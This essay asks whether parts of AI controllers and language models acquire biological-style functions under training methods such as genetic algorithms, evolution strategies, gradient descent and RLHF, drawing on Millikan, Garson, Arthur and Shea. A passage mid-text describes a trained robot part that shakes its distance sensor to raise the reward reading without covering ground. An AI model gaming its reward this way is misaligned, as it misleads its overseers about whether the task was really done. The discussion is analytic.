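| (−0.1, 0), worse than the parent | Copies the parent into a second array, alters and scores the copy, deletes the copy | Alters the only array, scores it, subtracts the change |
| (0.1, 0), better than the parent | Copies the parent into a second array, alters and scores the copy, deletes the original | Alters the only array, scores it, leaves the change |

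Apart from rounding errors, both programs try the same variants, get the same scores and finish with the same controller. A programmer might choose the second one just to save memory. Can that choice determine whether the steadying cluster has a function?

A defender of copying could accept that the two controllers differ in function, since the theory already allows identical things to do so. But Millikan's accidental duplicate has no history that would explain its fitness for anything, while these two controllers share every trial and every decision. Roloff himself holds that philosophers should judge theoretical terms by what they explain. "The cluster is there because it steadied the robot" explains as much in one program as in the other, so by that standard the difference is unacceptable.

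It is better to treat the two programs alike, and biology offers some precedent. Godfrey-Smith (2009) points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that a retrovirus causes a cell to build new virus particles but contributes none of their material. He counts this as reproduction because the parent determines the form of the offspring. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins of its kind misfold, so it reshapes things that already exist. Godfrey-Smith finds it a very dubious case of reproduction, but he uses it to show that reproduction shades into transformation. He requires that we can tell which individual came from which, and roughly where one ends and another begins. If the individuals are the settings that a program has run, both programs produce the same pedigree.

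A stricter defender could treat the two programs alike by denying functions to both. Some biologists prefer the word "multiplication" to "reproduction", and "multiplication" suggests more than the replacement of one thing by another, which is all that keep-if-better search does. Millikan's definition, however, accepts an effect that explains why the item itself came about by copying, even if the family has not spread. Counting both programs is therefore closer to her theory, but if overwriting an array can produce a descendant, then apparently a gradient step can too.

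### Lineages without differences in success

The modern evolution strategy makes many copies, since every variant is an altered copy of the parent, whether the program stores it separately or perturbs the parent in place. But the program makes 30 variants in every round, whether the parent steadies the robot well or lets it fall over. What the cluster does therefore explains neither why the program copies it nor how many copies the program makes.

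The variants themselves leave no descendants of the ordinary sort. In the toy example, the new parent is at (0.1, 0.05) partly because the variant at (−0.1, 0) pushed it the other way. Millikan's definition requires that the new parent resemble the variant and that it would have been different had the variant been different. Only the second condition is met. The better variants look more like parents, because the update moves towards them. Calling the new parent their joint offspring leaves out the worse variants, which contributed by being unlike the result. Slopes from paired perturbations raise the same problem, since half of every measurement comes from the worse member of a pair.

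Gradient descent makes no variants, so any lineage would have to consist of successive states of one network. Surprisingly, these states pass Millikan's test for reproduction. With a step size of 0.025, the update for x in the toy example is

x′ = x − 0.05(x − 2) = 0.95x + 0.1

If x had been larger by 1 before the step, it would have been larger by 0.95 after it. The new value resembles the old one because it depends on the old one. This dependence fades, and after 100 steps a difference of 1 in the starting value has shrunk to less than 0.006. The final value would have been nearly the same anyway, so it is related to the starting value more as a child's left arm is to a parent's than as a photocopy is to its original. Networks with many good solutions can depend on their starting points for much longer.

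Millikan foresaw cases like this. In a passage Roloff quotes, she observes that the earth's position and velocity last year also reproduced themselves this year, and a different position last year would have meant a different one now. She excludes the orbit by requiring selection. At least on a plain reading, that requirement also excludes gradient descent, because each state has exactly one successor and there was no rival controller without the cluster.

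The earlier states of the network cannot serve as the rivals. They had weaker clusters and fell over more often, so the cluster correlates with steadying, but this correlation does not explain why the program continued from the later state. It would have done so even if the later state had been worse, as it did when the oversized step jumped past the peak. In breeding, copying passes on the parent's numbers with some noise, and competition among the copies corrects them. In gradient descent, one operation both passes on the numbers and corrects them, so no member of the lineage ever outcompetes another.

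Copying may happen after training. Suppose engineers train twenty controllers by gradient descent and install copies of the steadiest one in a thousand robots. Those copies exist because the original steadied its robot better than the other controllers did, so they meet Millikan's conditions for a direct function, though the original does not. Kingsbury would still want repeated cycles before calling this selection.

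### Functions that come from the producer

In Millikan's theory, a product can also have a function without being a copy. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains this with Millikan's example of a chameleon. The chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. This function is *relational* because it specifies a relation, not a particular colour. On a green and brown background, the skin has the function of turning green and brown, even if no ancestor produced that exact pattern. The resulting pattern has the *derived* function of hiding the chameleon.

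A product gets only the functions that its producer performs through it. A bee's dance mechanism produces a dance, the dance sends other bees towards flowers, and those bees bring back nectar. A particular dance can therefore have the function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has danced it before.

Training code can plausibly fit this pattern. Engineers copy and reuse it because networks trained with it have done their tasks, so it has the direct function of producing networks that do whatever task the engineer sets. If the task is walking, the resulting network has the derived function of walking.

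The cluster does not automatically have a function just because the whole network does. Roloff's treatment of learning in brains suggests how it could get one. An evolved mechanism has the function of strengthening neurons whose behaviour succeeded. If certain neurons made an octopus fight crabs successfully, then causing it to fight crabs becomes their derived function. Training code likewise adjusts connections so that they reduce the error. If making these adjustments is one of the code's functions, and the cluster reduces the error by steadying, then steadying is the cluster's derived function.

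This reverses the usual ranking of the algorithms in one respect. The backpropagation code raised the strength of the sensor connection from 1 to 1.4 in order to correct the motor's response, so the change, unlike a lucky mutation, could have a derived function from the start.

Garson finds this move inelegant, because it first denies functions to things that do not reproduce and then gives them functions of a lower rank. Roloff replies that derived functions are not an extra clause. Some producers have the function of making things that fit their circumstances, and giving such a thing a derived function only describes the producer's function in a particular case. He adds that a theory based on persistence would have derived functions too. This answers Garson's objection well, but it makes the function of a trained part depend on the history of the code that trained it. A wholly new algorithm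 has no such history, so when the Berlin students first ran their random rules on the jointed plate, only their own purposes could have given the plate's flat shape a function.

Designers can give a network the functions they intended, such as walking, but a trained network also does things nobody intended. One example is the part that shakes the distance sensor and so raises the reading. In a bred robot, shaking the sensor is the part's direct function. In a robot trained by gradient descent, the function would have to come from the engineer or the code, and the engineer wanted the robot to cover distance, not shake its sensor. If the code's function is to raise the recorded reward, the part may have the derived function of shaking the sensor. If the code's function is to produce robots that really cover ground, the part has the derived function of helping them do so, and it fails. The code's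 history supports both descriptions, since raising the reward has usually been the way to get the task done.

Drugs produce a similar case in animals. Dopamine normally signals that a behaviour has brought a reward, and strengthens the connections responsible. Amphetamines and nicotine release dopamine directly, which strengthens the connections that lead an animal to seek the drug. Garson and David Papineau argue that those connections have the function of seeking the drug, and that this function could not have come from evolution's design for learning. Roloff disagrees, arguing that on Millikan's theory a product can have derived functions even if the process that made it worked somewhat differently than in past successes. Otherwise there could be no false beliefs, since they too come from belief-forming mechanisms working in less than ideal conditions.

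Roloff shows that the strengthened connections can have *some* derived function, but it is less clear which one. The learning mechanism spread because it led animals to food and other real benefits, so its products might have the function of obtaining those, and drug-seeking would be a failure to do so. Drug-seeking is the function only if the mechanism is described as reinforcing whatever preceded the dopamine. Millikan also doesn't define how closely the process must resemble past successes. Both uncertainties apply to the sensor-shaking part too, whereas its direct function in the bred robot is clear.

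Direct and derived functions can conflict. Millikan's example is "pass the salt", which has the direct function of getting someone to pass the salt but can have a contrary derived function if the speaker is sarcastic. In the bred robot, the same part could have the direct function of shaking the sensor and the derived function of helping the robot walk.

### Clay crystals and ball bearings

The view that functions require copying also seems to assign functions to too many things. Garson cites Mark Bedau's 1991 argument that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection under certain conditions. Yet a crystal that fails to split in two is not malfunctioning. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates every ball bearing that falls into its gaps. Smooth bearings are more likely to fall in than rough ones, so they come to outnumber the rough ones. Schaffner does not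 think this gives smoothness a function.

Defenders of copying can answer that they never claimed copying was enough for a function. Kingsbury offers only necessary conditions, and Millikan describes her own rough statement of the theory as "close to sufficient". The crystals and bearings are consistent with the claim that everything with a direct function is a copy. But this answer weakens the argument from rocks. If the theory needs a further condition to exclude crystals, that condition might exclude rocks too, and then copying would not be needed to exclude them.

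They can also accept that smoothness has a function in Schaffner's machine. Roloff's method favours this because it gives more weight to explanation than to how people ordinarily use the word "function". Smooth bearings are common because smoothness got earlier bearings into the gaps, and a copy too rough to fall in would be defective in that respect.

If bred controllers have functions, it is hard to deny that the bearings do too, because a genetic algorithm is also a machine that duplicates whatever passes its test. An engineer chose the test for the controllers, while the gaps that test the bearings are an accident of construction, but selected-effects functions do not depend on anyone's intentions. Garson hoped that requiring a population would help both the traditional theory and his own with such cases.

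## The view that functions require a population of competitors

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, requires a population of competitors but not copying. He defines a trait's function as whatever it did that made it reproduce more than its rivals in the population, or simply outlast them. He calls outlasting rivals *differential retention*. The definition still covers reproduction, so everything that has a function on the traditional theory keeps it, including the steadying cluster in a bred controller. The two theories differ on things that never reproduce.

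### Outlasting a rival

Garson's main argument is that a history of outlasting rivals, like a history of copying, distinguishes functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there and allows for malfunction. Garson concludes that anyone who accepts the traditional theory for these reasons should also accept functions that come from retention. The argument assumes that there is no other good reason to prefer the traditional theory, but it does not depend on how closely a history of outlasting rivals resembles natural selection. Garson concedes that it could count in favour of the traditional theory if biologists sometimes simply mean "evolved by natural selection" when they speak of functions.

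His chief example is the selection of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for several months. In a normal cat, about 80% of the cells in the visual cortex respond to either eye. In these kittens, the vast majority responded only to the open eye. Kittens raised in the dark kept about the normal proportion of cells that respond to either eye, so disuse alone cannot explain the change. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that synapses carrying signals from the open eye had displaced the others.

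*Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) discusses what the synapses might be competing for. One candidate is a growth substance made by the receiving cell. When experimenters supplied extra, the usual bands of cells dominated by one eye did not form. When they withheld it, the inputs from both eyes decayed.

A surviving synapse has no parent and no offspring, but on Garson's theory it acquires the function of carrying visual information, because carrying that information is why it outlasted its rival.

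Garson denies that every useful change in the brain creates a function. Under Hebb's rule, a connection strengthens when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire. Suppose cell A's connection to C strengthens through use while B's connection to D weakens. If neither connection affects the other, Garson says, the two might as well be in different people's brains, and no selection has taken place. Hebb's rule can at most amplify functions that already exist. A connection can therefore grow stronger because of what it does without acquiring a function, which already poses a problem for the claim that gradient descent creates selected-effects functions.

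### Rocks that collide and rocks that compete

If outlasting others is enough for a function, the hardness of rocks on a beach seems to have the function of resisting waves. Garson first answered that scattered rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others. Neander then asked him to imagine the rocks in a pile, where they do affect one another's chances of lasting because the waves rub them together and the harder ones wear down the softer.

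In reply, Garson borrowed a measure from Matthewson called *linkage*, the share of possible pairs in a group whose members affect each other. Ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one make 45 possible pairs, but only 18 pairs touch, so their linkage is 0.4. In a newborn rat, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one still does. One neuron's success means failure for all the others, so their linkage is nearly perfect.

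Critics responded with cases in which most of the rocks can affect most of the others. Peter Schulte imagined them smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain, and Conley imagined them in a rock tumbler. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, described stones small enough for each wave to lift and mix. Bourrat points out the odd result that small stones stirred by the waves would count as a population, while a pile of larger ones would not.

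Schulte's own solution was to require competition. In his sense, one individual competes with another only if it harms the other's chances by doing something that improves its own. A mouse that outruns another to a food pellet is competing with it, but a mouse that falls off a ledge and lands on another is not. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one is not competing either, because it gains nothing and even wears down a little itself.

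Bourrat objects to the whole strategy. Garson had criticized the traditional theory for arbitrarily restricting functions to things that are copied, but his own restriction to interacting populations looks just as arbitrary. Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria growing in more nutrient broth than they can use. The strain that divides faster becomes more common without affecting the other, and Lewontin counted this as natural selection. The simplest mathematical models of selection also give each type a fixed fitness, regardless of the other types. Bourrat would accept that the rocks have functions but call those functions uninteresting, because things that merely persist cannot build up complex adaptations.

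Garson replied in 2024 that functions are supposed to be independent of anyone's mind, so the populations they depend on must be too. If a population is just whatever lives in a certain area, the investigator has to decide whether to count the wolves of northern Idaho or those of all North America. Interactions between animals don't depend on such decisions. As for the rocks, biologists never describe one as malfunctioning, and a definition of what they mean by "function" should fit that usage.

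This is a good reason to prefer interactions to lines on a map, but it doesn't answer Lewontin's example. It is also a mind-independent fact that one strain became more common because it divided faster.

Garson accepted Schulte's main idea with two changes. First, he required a common resource, because competitors need something to compete over. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking harms others through the same activity that benefits itself, but it isn't competing with them. Second, he allowed for cooperation, because animals can help one another reach the water as well as keep one another away. On his amended definition, a population consists of individuals of the same type whose use of common resources affects the others' ability to use them, and so their prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing. Rocks rolling down a mountain use no common resource, so they are not a population.

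The amended definition excludes less than Garson wants. If Schaffner's machine has only a few gaps, and a ball bearing in a gap keeps others out, then the gaps are a common resource and smoothness counts as having a function. Even the shape of a stone can qualify if a shore has a few sheltered crevices, and wedge-shaped stones lodge in them and keep other stones out. The wedged stones then outlast the rest because their shape helped them occupy the crevices.

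The phrase "of the same type" is also a problem, because different species compete for resources too. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* argues that this clause is either arbitrary or, on a more principled reading, allows competition between species to create functions. This problem doesn't arise for whole networks in a search algorithm, because the candidates normally all have the same layout.

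In *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, Dussault and Bouchard (2025) call Garson's case against the traditional theory strong but doubt that ecosystems meet his conditions. His population requirement may therefore exclude ecosystems, which a theory of retention seemed well suited to include.

### Competing for a place

Genetic algorithms easily meet Garson's conditions. When Such and colleagues ran one on Atari games, about a thousand networks competed for 20 places as parents of the next generation. Each network that took a place kept another out, and any network could in principle displace any other, so linkage was complete. If a cluster won places by steadying a robot, steadying the robot would be its function on Garson's definition, as it is on Millikan's.

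The two theories differ on random search. On the copying view, the parts of the random network that did well at Frostbite have no functions of their own. But the random networks competed for a single place, that of the best network found, and this one won because of how it played. On Garson's definition, the parts responsible acquired functions when it won, though they had none when the random-number generator produced them. There was only one round of selection, but the definition does not require more.

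In keep-if-better search, the parent and its variant compete for one place. Two candidates make a very small population, but Garson allows synapse selection between as few as two neurons connected to the same target. Linkage is also complete, because the only possible pair of candidates is in competition.

Garson's theory also avoids the puzzle about whether a program copies an array or overwrites it. A program that overwrites never stores the parent and the variant at once, but the two still compete for the array, because the parent does not return if the variant stays. A change that wins on the last trial does not meet Kingsbury's conditions for having a function, but on Garson's theory it has one immediately, because it has already outcompeted a rival.

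### Three rewards and a normalization setting

The modern evolution strategy is harder to classify. The program discards every variant after one evaluation, however well it performed. So if "reproduction" means that a variant becomes a parent, and "retention" means that it lasts, the variants don't form a population in Garson's sense.

A defender could loosen the definition and treat a variant's weight in the update as its share in the next parent. Whether the variants then compete depends on how the program turns rewards into weights. Suppose variant A walks 2 metres and variant B walks 4. The table shows B's weight for different distances walked by a third variant, C.

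| Distance walked by C | B's weight with raw rewards | B's weight with ranks from −0.5 to 0.5 | B's weight with z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 4 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| 6 metres | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 metres | 4 | 0 | −0.46 |

With raw rewards, B's contribution depends only on how far B walks, so the variants resemble Lewontin's bacteria in unlimited broth. With ranks, B loses influence when C overtakes it. With z-scores, the program moves the parent away from B if C performs very well.

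Z-scores always add up to zero, so one variant's weight can rise only if the others' weights fall. This makes influence over the next parent a limited resource. Some computer models of the brain similarly keep the total strength of a cell's inputs constant, so strengthening one synapse weakens others. Garson describes this rule as a way of modelling competition.

On this looser reading, an engineer could create or abolish functions by changing a normalization setting. The toy search with two parameters makes this hard to believe. If the program uses the four variants' raw scores as weights, each variant's contribution is independent of the others, whereas if it first subtracts the average score, every weight depends on all four. The variants come in opposite pairs, so the average cancels out of the sum, and both versions of the program move the parent to exactly (0.1, 0.05). The two versions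 could run the same variants in every round and finish with the same controller, yet its parts would have functions only if the program had subtracted the average.

Garson could reply that the supply of a resource also determines whether synapses compete. But the extra growth substance changed how the visual cortex developed, whereas subtracting the average does not affect the controller's development. If the competition makes no difference to which parts the controller ends up with, it cannot help explain why they are there.

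Other kinds of normalization do affect the result, but not always in a way that supports the population view. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) trained language models of three sizes to solve mathematical problems and classify questions, with a reward that depended only on the number of correct answers. At each step, the program tried only two random directions, moving the parameters both ways along each and comparing the scores.

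With two directions, z-scores always give one a positive weight and the other an equal negative weight, however small the difference between them. Suppose moving forwards gains one more correct answer than moving backwards along the first direction, and two more along the second. The program then moves backwards along the first direction, even though moving forwards gave more correct answers, because the second direction did better.

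With z-scores, accuracy collapsed towards zero for all three models on both tasks. With the raw differences, it improved in five of the six cases and held steady in the other, where the smallest model was too weak at mathematics to benefit. Cho and Han do not claim that two directions are always enough, and other researchers have used z-scores successfully with 30 variants. But in these experiments the models improved only with the raw differences, when the directions did not compete for influence. On the looser version of Garson's definition, whatever parts produced the gains would have no functions.

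### Rivals inside one network

Gradient descent trains a single network with no rivals, and the network's successive states don't compete with each other because each automatically replaces the last. Some training methods compare several answers sampled from one model, but there the competitors are answers rather than networks. *Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) describes ordinary training as lacking competition akin to natural selection and proposes a way to add it, but the competitors it introduces are training examples, which are not parts of the network.

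It is more promising to look for a population among the parts of a single network. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, suggests that training selects among a large network's initial random weights. Gradient descent strengthens patterns that reduce the error and weakens others, until a useful set of weights stabilises. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) makes the same suggestion. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) identifies the initial variation with "weight patterns", meaning combinations of several connected parameters. The steadying cluster could then be a pattern that outcompeted others.

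Francis Crick complained in 1989 that almost any theory of brain development could be called a theory of synaptic selection, because any such theory has some synapses growing stronger and others weaker. The same complaint applies here. Garson answers that to call a process selection, one must say which individuals are involved and show that they affect one another's chances of lasting.

Weight patterns are hard to treat as individuals because one parameter can belong to many patterns. Single connections are easier to count. Garson estimates a linkage of about 0.08 for the main cells in one region of the hippocampus, lower than for the pile of rocks. He also keeps his populations small, limiting each to the synapses that compete for the same target. The nearest equivalent in a controller is a set of connections to the same motor.

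Suppose two sensors are connected to a motor. The first reports 2, the second reports 1, and the correct response is 5. Both connections start with a strength of zero. Gradient descent, taking small steps, strengthens the first connection twice as fast as the second and brings them to 2 and 1, since 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Without the first connection, the second would have grown to 5.

The first connection therefore corrects error that the second would otherwise have corrected. If we treat error as a resource, the two connections compete for it. Hebb's rule alone does not guarantee this competition. Connections can also help each other. If a signal passes through two in a row, strengthening one makes the error more sensitive to changes in the other. Garson's definition allows for both kinds of interaction, so the connections arguably form a population.

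It is less clear that any connection outlasts a rival. The second connection ends up weaker than the first but remains in the network. This may not be decisive, because Garson sometimes counts being strengthened more than a rival as differential retention. But a connection from a sensor that always outputs zero has no effect on the error, so plain gradient descent leaves it at its random starting strength, and this useless connection lasts as long as the useful ones.

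Engineers often add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Useless connections then fade, while useful ones last because the gradient keeps restoring them. Whether a connection lasts therefore depends on what it does, but not on competition, since a useless connection would fade even without competitors.

Describing training as selection from an initial pool also has a problem. Neither connection in the example started with a strength of 2 or 1. Gradient descent produced those values, and it would be odd to say it selected them. Garson draws a similar contrast in the brain between *neural selection*, which removes some of a surplus of synapses, and *neural construction*, which builds or strengthens synapses as activity requires. He thinks construction does not create new functions, and the example looks much more like construction. In a large network, some random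 patterns may start with an advantage that training amplifies, and Erden's description fits those cases better.

Erden notes that training doesn't add new variation to what it has already built without disrupting it. Defenders of neural selection, by contrast, say the brain produces and removes synapses in repeated rounds. Garson's definition requires only that one thing outlast another, not that the process repeat, so this difference matters less for his theory than it may seem.

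Competition between connections is much clearer if engineers prune the network after training. If they keep only a tenth of the connections, deleting those whose removal impairs the robot's performance least, the connections compete for a fixed number of places. Those in the steadying cluster keep their places because they steady the robot. On Garson's definition, they acquire the function of steadying it during pruning, even if their strengths don't change. Gradient descent alone doesn't limit the number of connections, so it can preserve the steadying cluster without removing anything else.

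## The view that retention for an effect is enough

Under pruning, the steadying cluster competes with rivals to stay in the controller, but on a more permissive view it doesn't need rivals to have a function. On this view, if the cluster is still there because it steadied the robot, then steadying is its function, even if the program never copied it and it displaced nothing else.

Most of the support for this view comes from work on how selection builds unlikely things, not from work on functions. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, takes the idea from Neander's two 1995 papers, part of an exchange with Sober about what natural selection can explain. Neander's example is a lottery in which the winning ticket has seven numbers between 1 and 30. A player who guesses all seven at random each time needs about 22 billion tries on average. A player who uses *cumulative selection*,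 keeping every correct number and guessing only the others, needs fewer than 80.

Neander's own theory of function refers to natural selection, so she was not arguing that lottery tickets have functions. But her example helps with a difficulty about single networks. If selection explains only how common a trait is, as Garson holds, then a past effect explains nothing when there is just one network. In the lottery, keeping the early successes explains how such an improbable ticket came about, even with only one ticket and an eraser.

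### Three conditions and a combination lock

Arthur wants to explain adaptation in things that are hard to treat as populations, such as a grove of cloned aspens, or the Earth's life and environment taken as a single system. On his account, a system undergoes cumulative selection on its features if it meets three conditions:

1. The values of the features vary randomly over time (*variation*).
2. Some states last longer than others (*differential persistence*).
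3. The current state is about as persistent as recent states were (*memory*).

A state's persistence is the time it takes to change by a set amount, and an adaptation is a feature value that makes the state more persistent. The more persistent a change makes the state, the longer the next change takes to come, so the system spends most of its time in persistent states. In a population of finches that inherit their beak shapes, these conditions become the usual ones for natural selection, and beak shapes persist through reproduction.

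Arthur's main model adapts one by Richard Dawkins. A combination lock has 23 wheels, each of which can show any letter from A to Z, and the target is METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Dawkins bred whole strings of letters, but Arthur needs only one lock. For an alphabet of b letters and a target of length L, the average numbers of tries are

blind guessing: bᴸ
fixing letters in order: bL − (L − 1)
fixing letters in any order: about b × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L)

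Blind guessing takes 26²³ tries, or about 3.5 × 10³². At one try per second, that would take roughly a quadrillion times the age of the universe.

When letters are fixed in order, a letter counts only after all the letters before it are right. The first letter takes 26 tries on average. Each later one takes 25, because it may already be right when its turn comes. The total is 26 + 22 × 25 = 576 tries, or just under ten minutes. Arthur treats this as the worst feasible case, in which only one sequence of intermediate stages is viable. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time is harder if every stage must be an English word.

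If the letters can come right in any order, the search is faster still. With 23 wheels wrong, the chance that at least one comes right on a given try is about 59%, so the average wait is less than two tries. With one wheel wrong, the average wait is 26 tries. The formula gives an average of about 97 tries for the whole search.

Even a billion people making a billion blind guesses each could expect to find a phrase of only 12 letters. Arthur accordingly calls an adaptation complex if a random search would take unreasonably long to find it. Random search found an impressive Frostbite player in under an hour, so that player was not complex in this sense. Millikan could therefore restrict her claim about well-fitted things to those too complex to find blindly.

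The memory condition limits how often the search may lose what it has gained. Suppose that wheels showing correct letters also spin now and then. Arthur requires each letter to be right at least 22/23 of the time, which for this phrase allows a correct wheel to spin about once in 550 tries. If correct wheels spin much more often, the search loses letters too quickly to build on them.

These numbers are the same whether the player copies the correct letters onto a new ticket or rubs out the wrong ones on the old ticket. The retention view therefore avoids the puzzle about programs that copy an array and programs that overwrite it. On this view, it also does not matter whether an evolution strategy subtracts the average reward, if the controller develops the same way in both cases.

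Sober thought selection happens only in populations. Arthur replies that people select a dish from one menu or a station on one radio. These examples show little more than that "select" has several uses, but the difference between 97 tries and 26²³ doesn't depend on the word.

The lock model is an easy case in one respect, because each wheel is tested separately. A robot's controller gets a single score for the distance the robot walks, so an evolutionary algorithm can keep bad parameter values along with good ones. Backpropagation is closer to the lock, since it computes a separate correction for each parameter.

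### Why a sieve fails

A *progressive sieve* is a cylinder with a series of ever finer meshes, and Sober's toy is a small one. If someone pours in gravel, only the smallest grains reach the bottom. Arthur denies that this is cumulative selection, even though each mesh seems to build on the sorting done by the one above. A single grain stays the same size all the way down, so it has no variation. The collection changes as the meshes hold grains back, but nothing generates new sizes at random. The same reasoning excludes rocks worn down on a beach, whether or not they compete.

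Random search generates variation, but it fails the memory condition because each new network is generated independently of the last. On Garson's theory, parts of the winning Frostbite network acquired functions because the network outperformed the other candidates. Someone who bases functions on Arthur's conditions would deny this.

By Sober's test, the sieve still selects for smallness. Anyone who uses Arthur's conditions to define functions must therefore explain why selection for a property isn't enough. The best answer is that the sieve explains why the grains at the bottom are small but not how grains of that size came to exist, whereas the lock explains how the phrase itself came about.

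### Gradient descent as cumulative selection

Arthur argues that stochastic gradient descent meets all three conditions. The network is the system, and its parameters are the features. They vary randomly because each step uses a random selection of the training data. States near the optimum last longer than states far from it because their gradients are smaller, so they change more slowly. The learning rate is small, so each state resembles the one before.

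The connection between a sensor and a motor illustrates the second condition. Its strength began at 1, and the best value was 1.5. The first step added 0.4, and the next two would add 0.08 and 0.016, bringing the strength to 1.496. The steps shrink because the motor's response is getting closer to the correct one. The connection now stays near 1.5 because at that strength it corrects the lurch. This is the best case for the retention view, because a past effect explains why something is still there even though it never had a rival and was never copied.

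Arthur's reservation is that the variation isn't purely random, since the gradient steers it. He thinks including such biased search does little harm, and compares it to domestication, where breeders control how the offspring vary. Even if steered change can count as selection, the comparison is loose, because a breeder still has to wait for a useful variant to appear. Arthur offers the case mostly to stimulate new ideas.

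The word "randomly" causes a further problem. A program can also compute every step from all the training data, in which case nothing random happens after the starting values are set. Two controllers could finish with nearly the same parameter values, one trained on random handfuls of examples and the other on the full set, and only the first would meet the variation condition. It is hard to believe that sampling noise gives the steadying cluster its function. A defender would do better to drop "randomly" and require only that the parameters change, but that makes the conditions even easier to meet.

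### The marble in the bowl

They are already very easy to meet. Suppose someone puts a marble near the rim of an oiled bowl and keeps the table trembling. The oil stops the marble from gathering speed, so it creeps downhill, faster where the bowl is steeper, while the trembling jolts it at random. Its distance from the centre shrinks by 5% each second, just as the distance between x and its best value shrank by 5% with each step of gradient descent in the toy search. The jolts move the marble about a millimetre at a time.

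The marble's position varies randomly, so it meets the variation condition. It shows differential persistence, since ten centimetres from the centre the marble moves a centimetre in two or three seconds, but at the centre it takes several minutes on average to stray that far. It has memory because it never leaps across the bowl, which keeps its present position about as stable as its recent ones. By Arthur's conditions, the marble undergoes cumulative selection for being at the bottom.

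Arthur can't easily exclude the marble, because he counts very similar cases as cumulative selection. One is a population's sex ratio, which varies by chance, lasts longer near 50:50, and doesn't swing from 10:90 to 90:10 in one generation. Another comes from Daisyworld, a model planet where black daisies warm the surface by absorbing sunlight and white ones cool it by reflecting sunlight. If only black daisies grow, the planet's reflectivity still settles at an equilibrium, though not at the value that suits the daisies best.

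Arthur could say that the marble does undergo cumulative selection, but that gravity explains its position better. He says much the same about the sex ratio, where he concedes that his description adds nothing to the standard explanation. This is reasonable for a theory of how unlikely states arise, which is all he proposes. But a theory of function needs to allow for malfunction, and a marble that gets knocked back up the side of the bowl isn't malfunctioning.

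Requiring the result to be complex in Arthur's sense doesn't help. A defender might add this requirement because a marble dropped at random could easily land near the middle. But suppose a tray holds 23 bowls with a marble in each, and the bottom takes up one twenty-sixth of each bowl's area. The chance that 23 marbles dropped at random all land at the bottom is one in 26²³, the same as the chance of guessing the phrase. Shaking the tray brings nearly all of them there within a few minutes.

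The marble stays at the bottom because the forces on it balance there, not because of any effect of being there. The steadying cluster, by contrast, moves a leg, the leg's movement changes the error, and the error determines what happens to the cluster.

The same gap can occur inside a network. Suppose the motor can't respond with more than 10, and the connection from the sensor has reached a strength of 6. The connection sends a signal of 12 and the motor responds with 10, although the correct response is 3. The error is large, but a slightly weaker connection would still drive the motor to its limit, so the slope is zero and gradient descent leaves the strength at 6. This value lasts longer than 1.4, which was nearly right, so it counts as an adaptation on Arthur's definition. His premise that large losses produce large gradients is true of a simple bowl-shaped loss but not of every network.

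### Stabilization by outcomes

Nicholas Shea's theory of representation contains a stricter version of the retention view. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains that Shea describes three kinds of process that can stabilize a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way:

- natural selection, which spreads the disposition through a population;
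- contribution to the persistence of a single organism or system, as when a tendency to find food keeps an animal, and so the tendency, alive;
- learning from feedback, which reinforces behaviour that led to good outcomes.

An outcome counts as successful if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the disposition that now produces it. A frog snaps at little black things that fly past. Snapping at them benefited its ancestors because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, not because they were black. So a frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has failed, even though it behaved as frogs always do.

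The marble fails this test because it tended to roll downhill before it reached the bottom, and reaching the bottom doesn't strengthen that tendency. The stuck connection also fails, because no good outcome reinforced it. The connection that settled near 1.5 passes, since the network's tendency to correct a lurch developed through feedback on its earlier responses. Neither copying nor competition is necessary, as natural selection is only one of the three processes.

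Shea's list of processes matters as much as his definition of success. A river that flows to the sea deepens its channel and so reinforces its tendency to flow that way. By the definition alone, reaching the sea would be a success for the river. The list excludes the river because it isn't subject to natural selection and doesn't learn, unless "system" in the second item is read very loosely.

Garson denies that a connection gets a new function when activity merely builds or strengthens it without competition. On Shea's account it can get one if feedback from the outcome of the behaviour strengthened it, and not just the activity of the cells. Hebb's rule alone would not be enough, because it strengthens a connection whether or not the behaviour succeeds.

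### What feedback does for language models

Language models usually go through two kinds of training. In *pre-training*, the model predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text, and gradient descent reduces its errors. In later training, often called *fine-tuning*, engineers adjust the model to give better answers. One common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and that network's scores become the reward.

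Williams concludes that pre-training and training on human preferences give a model different tasks. Pre-training stabilizes a disposition to continue text in statistically likely ways, and the feedback favours the likeliest continuation even if it is false. Human raters can mark an answer down because it is false, so a model trained on their preferences can acquire the task of giving true answers.

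Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people have heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to give true answers, but has succeeded if its task is to predict text, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

The difference affects how researchers should interpret experiments. Williams discusses a study by Chen and colleagues, who found patterns in two language models' internal activity that corresponded to the latitude and longitude of places. When they pushed this activity away from a city's true position, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it towards the true position helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true. But the models had only been pre-trained, so on Williams's account the right measure was how probable the answers were as text.

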